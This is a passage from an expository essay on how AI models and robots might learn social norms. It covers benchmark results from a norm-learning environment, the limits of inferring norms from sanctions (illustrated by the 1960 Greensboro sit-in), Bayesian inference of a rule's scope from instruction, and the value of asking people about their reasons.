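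After 200 steps, Li and colleagues freeze this belief and test the newcomer three more times in the café and three times in an unfamiliar place, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes the task without ever breaking the norm. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new place |
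|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Best of four small open models | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Best reinforcement learner | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
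| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The human figures are the best performances on 25 of the norms, so they show that people can solve the tasks but don't measure how well an average person does. GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubles when it is given the norm, so most of its difficulty is in working out what the norm is.

The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw someone comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it mustn't move within six squares of anyone from another group. It watched other agents do this 173 times without a penalty and kept its belief until it received a penalty for one of its own moves. Since NormGym penalizes every breach, a single unpunished move should have refuted the belief. Most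 human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

The models also inferred too many rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were neither stated nor implied by the real norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found the same tendency to invent norms in a very different kind of learner.

The reinforcement learners practiced each norm for a million steps, with only penalties to learn it from. The better one solved a fair share of the access norms in the café, but almost none of that carried over to a new place. The other completed every task when Li and colleagues removed the penalties for breaches and collisions, but only 11% of its goals when they restored them, perhaps because it had learned to avoid places where it might be penalized. This suggests that norms are hard to learn from penalties by trial and error,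 but it doesn't test IRL, which learns from other people's behavior.

NormGym is easier than real life because its sanctions are immediate, visible and always correct, and there is only one norm, which never changes. But that norm is an arbitrary invention, so models can't draw on what they have read, as they can with ordinary moral norms such as the one against theft. The low scores suggest that models would struggle with the unwritten rules of a particular care home, not that they would fail to recognize shoplifting.

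### When the sanctions are wrong

Sanctions show which rules a community enforces, but not whether those rules are good. In 1960, four Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a whites-only lunch counter, and the staff refused to serve them. A robot watching that counter would have inferred that Black customers may not sit there. By Malle and colleagues' definition, it would have identified the norm correctly, since most people followed the rule and demanded that others did too. Cranefield and colleagues allow for occasional malicious sanctions, but the sanctions in Greensboro were systematic, so more data would have made the robot more certain of the rule.

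The strength of the reaction doesn't solve this problem either. Malle and colleagues use it to estimate how strongly a community insists on a norm, but people can insist very strongly on arbitrary or unjust rules. A reward learner would have the same difficulty, because it would infer that most people in the town valued segregation highly.

Not every angry reaction is a sanction, either. A cook who shouts when a child reaches for a hot pan is warning the child. A fine can also look like a price, as it apparently did to the parents in Haifa. A learner that sees only the payment can't tell the fine for stealing a trinket from the price of an expensive one, so it must already know what disapproval looks like.

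### Stating the norm

The owner could tell her robot not to steal. Instruction is the only evidence that can convey a prohibition that nobody has broken or been tempted to break. Telling the robot "Don't put anything in the coffee" conveys a rule that it could not learn from 30,000 uneventful records. Instruction can also cover what should happen after a breach. Many shops have a sign saying that customers must pay for whatever they break, and a robot that reads it can learn this rule without seeing anyone break something.

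Researchers have long tried to turn such sentences into something a robot can plan with. In *What to Do and How to Do It* (2009), Juraj Dzifcak, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues translated English commands for a robot into two formulas. One described the goal, in a relative of linear temporal logic that can also refer to alternative futures, and the other described the actions that would achieve it. Each word contributed a piece of the formula, and the sentence's grammar determined how the pieces fitted together. Language models have since made such translation much less dependent on hand-written dictionaries.

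The harder problem is that instructions are incomplete. Malle and colleagues expect them always to leave the context and the action underspecified. A robot that took "Don't take anything without paying" literally would try to pay for free leaflets and for its own receipt. Explicit instructions are also rare, since few laws are on public display and people seldom state norms aloud. Some instructions don't correspond to norms. If everyone in a library drinks coffee under a sign that forbids it, the sign is poor evidence of what people there expect.

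People nevertheless work out the scope of a rule from very little evidence. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) calls research on how people infer norms scarce and looks to Bayesian models of social reasoning for an explanation. Shaun Nichols and colleagues had made a similar proposal in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) to explain how children come to understand most moral rules as being about what a person does, not which outcomes she should prevent. They applied the size principle, which psychologists had used to explain how children learn words. If examples fit both a narrow rule and a wide one, the narrow rule is more likely, because under the wide rule it would be a coincidence that all the examples fell within the narrow one.

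Suppose a child knows of ten kinds of conduct that might count as breaking a rule about theft. Four of them consist of taking something and six of letting someone else take it. The child hears an adult criticize three offenses, and all three are cases of taking. If the rule covers only taking, and adults are equally likely to criticize any kind of offense, each example had a probability of 1/4. If the rule covers all ten kinds, each had a probability of 1/10. The three examples together favor the narrow rule by

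$$\left(\frac{1/4}{1/10}\right)^3 \approx 15.6$$

to one. If the child began with no preference between the two rules, it should now be about 94% confident in the narrow one.

This is the difference between "I commit a theft" and "a theft occurs". Customers' purchases could hardly ever reveal it. Three criticisms are enough here because they are examples of violations, which show what a rule forbids much more directly than compliance does. The conclusion depends on how adults choose what to criticize. If they notice a child taking a toy but not a child watching it happen, the examples would all be cases of taking under either rule, and a learner could not infer the rule's scope from them.

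### Asking people why

Asking someone a few questions about what they did can reveal the intentions, reasons, norms and alternatives that Arnold and colleagues think a recording of the act mostly leaves out. For example, a customer who walks out of a shop with an unpaid fire extinguisher may have forgotten she was holding it. If she took it deliberately, her reason may have been a fire next door. The norm against theft may give way in a fire, and it matters whether she would have paid if she hadn't been in a hurry.

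A learner can ask counterfactual questions instead of observing behavior in another environment. To distinguish the customer who fears the penalty from the one with a conscience, it could ask each whether she would have paid if nobody had been watching, rather than observe them in a shop with fewer cameras. To identify the customer who enjoys paying, it could ask what she would do if the trinket were worth less to her than its price. Questions also let the learner study terrible situations without creating them. For example, it could ask a customer whether she would steal medicine to save a life.

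People's answers can be false, which weakens this evidence. Suppose half the customers are fearful and half have a conscience. If 98% of those with a conscience say they would have paid unwatched, and 80% of the fearful ones say so too, that answer raises the probability that a customer has a conscience only from 50% to about 55%. An admission is much more informative, because a customer who says she would have stolen the trinket has about a 91% probability of being fearful.

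People also give false reasons sincerely. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. A customer who says that she pays because stealing is wrong may believe this and still start stealing once the cameras are gone. A question can also change what it is meant to measure, because a robot that asks a customer about walking out with the trinket can give her the idea.

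Behavior can expose some false answers. For example, a customer may say she would pay even if unwatched, then steal from a shop without cameras. Answers can also explain behavior that would otherwise mislead the learner, such as the farmer in the orchard not paying the cleaner. To use both, the learner must keep track of more than what people do.

### What a robot would need to know

According to Malle and colleagues, such a learner would have to represent each norm's type and context, and estimate how many people follow the norm and how strongly they demand it of each other. These two quantities usually rise together, but people can still insist on a norm that fewer and fewer of them obey. A robot could estimate how many people comply by observing and asking them. It could judge the strength of the demand from warnings and the severity of sanctions.

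They also give an example that a simple IRL learner would get wrong. If it watched a classroom without distinguishing people's roles, it would infer that the teacher breaks the norms that all the students follow. A designer could fix this by adding roles to the state, but only after realizing that roles matter.

Malle and colleagues therefore recommend starting a robot with a set of legal, moral and social norms for its role and letting it update them through instruction, observation, disapproval and asking for advice. They accept that some of its teachers will be bad, as some of a child's are, and trust the community to make up for them. Relying on the community seems reasonable when a few customers try to teach the robot to steal, but it wouldn't have helped a robot in Greensboro, where the community was enforcing the wrong rule.
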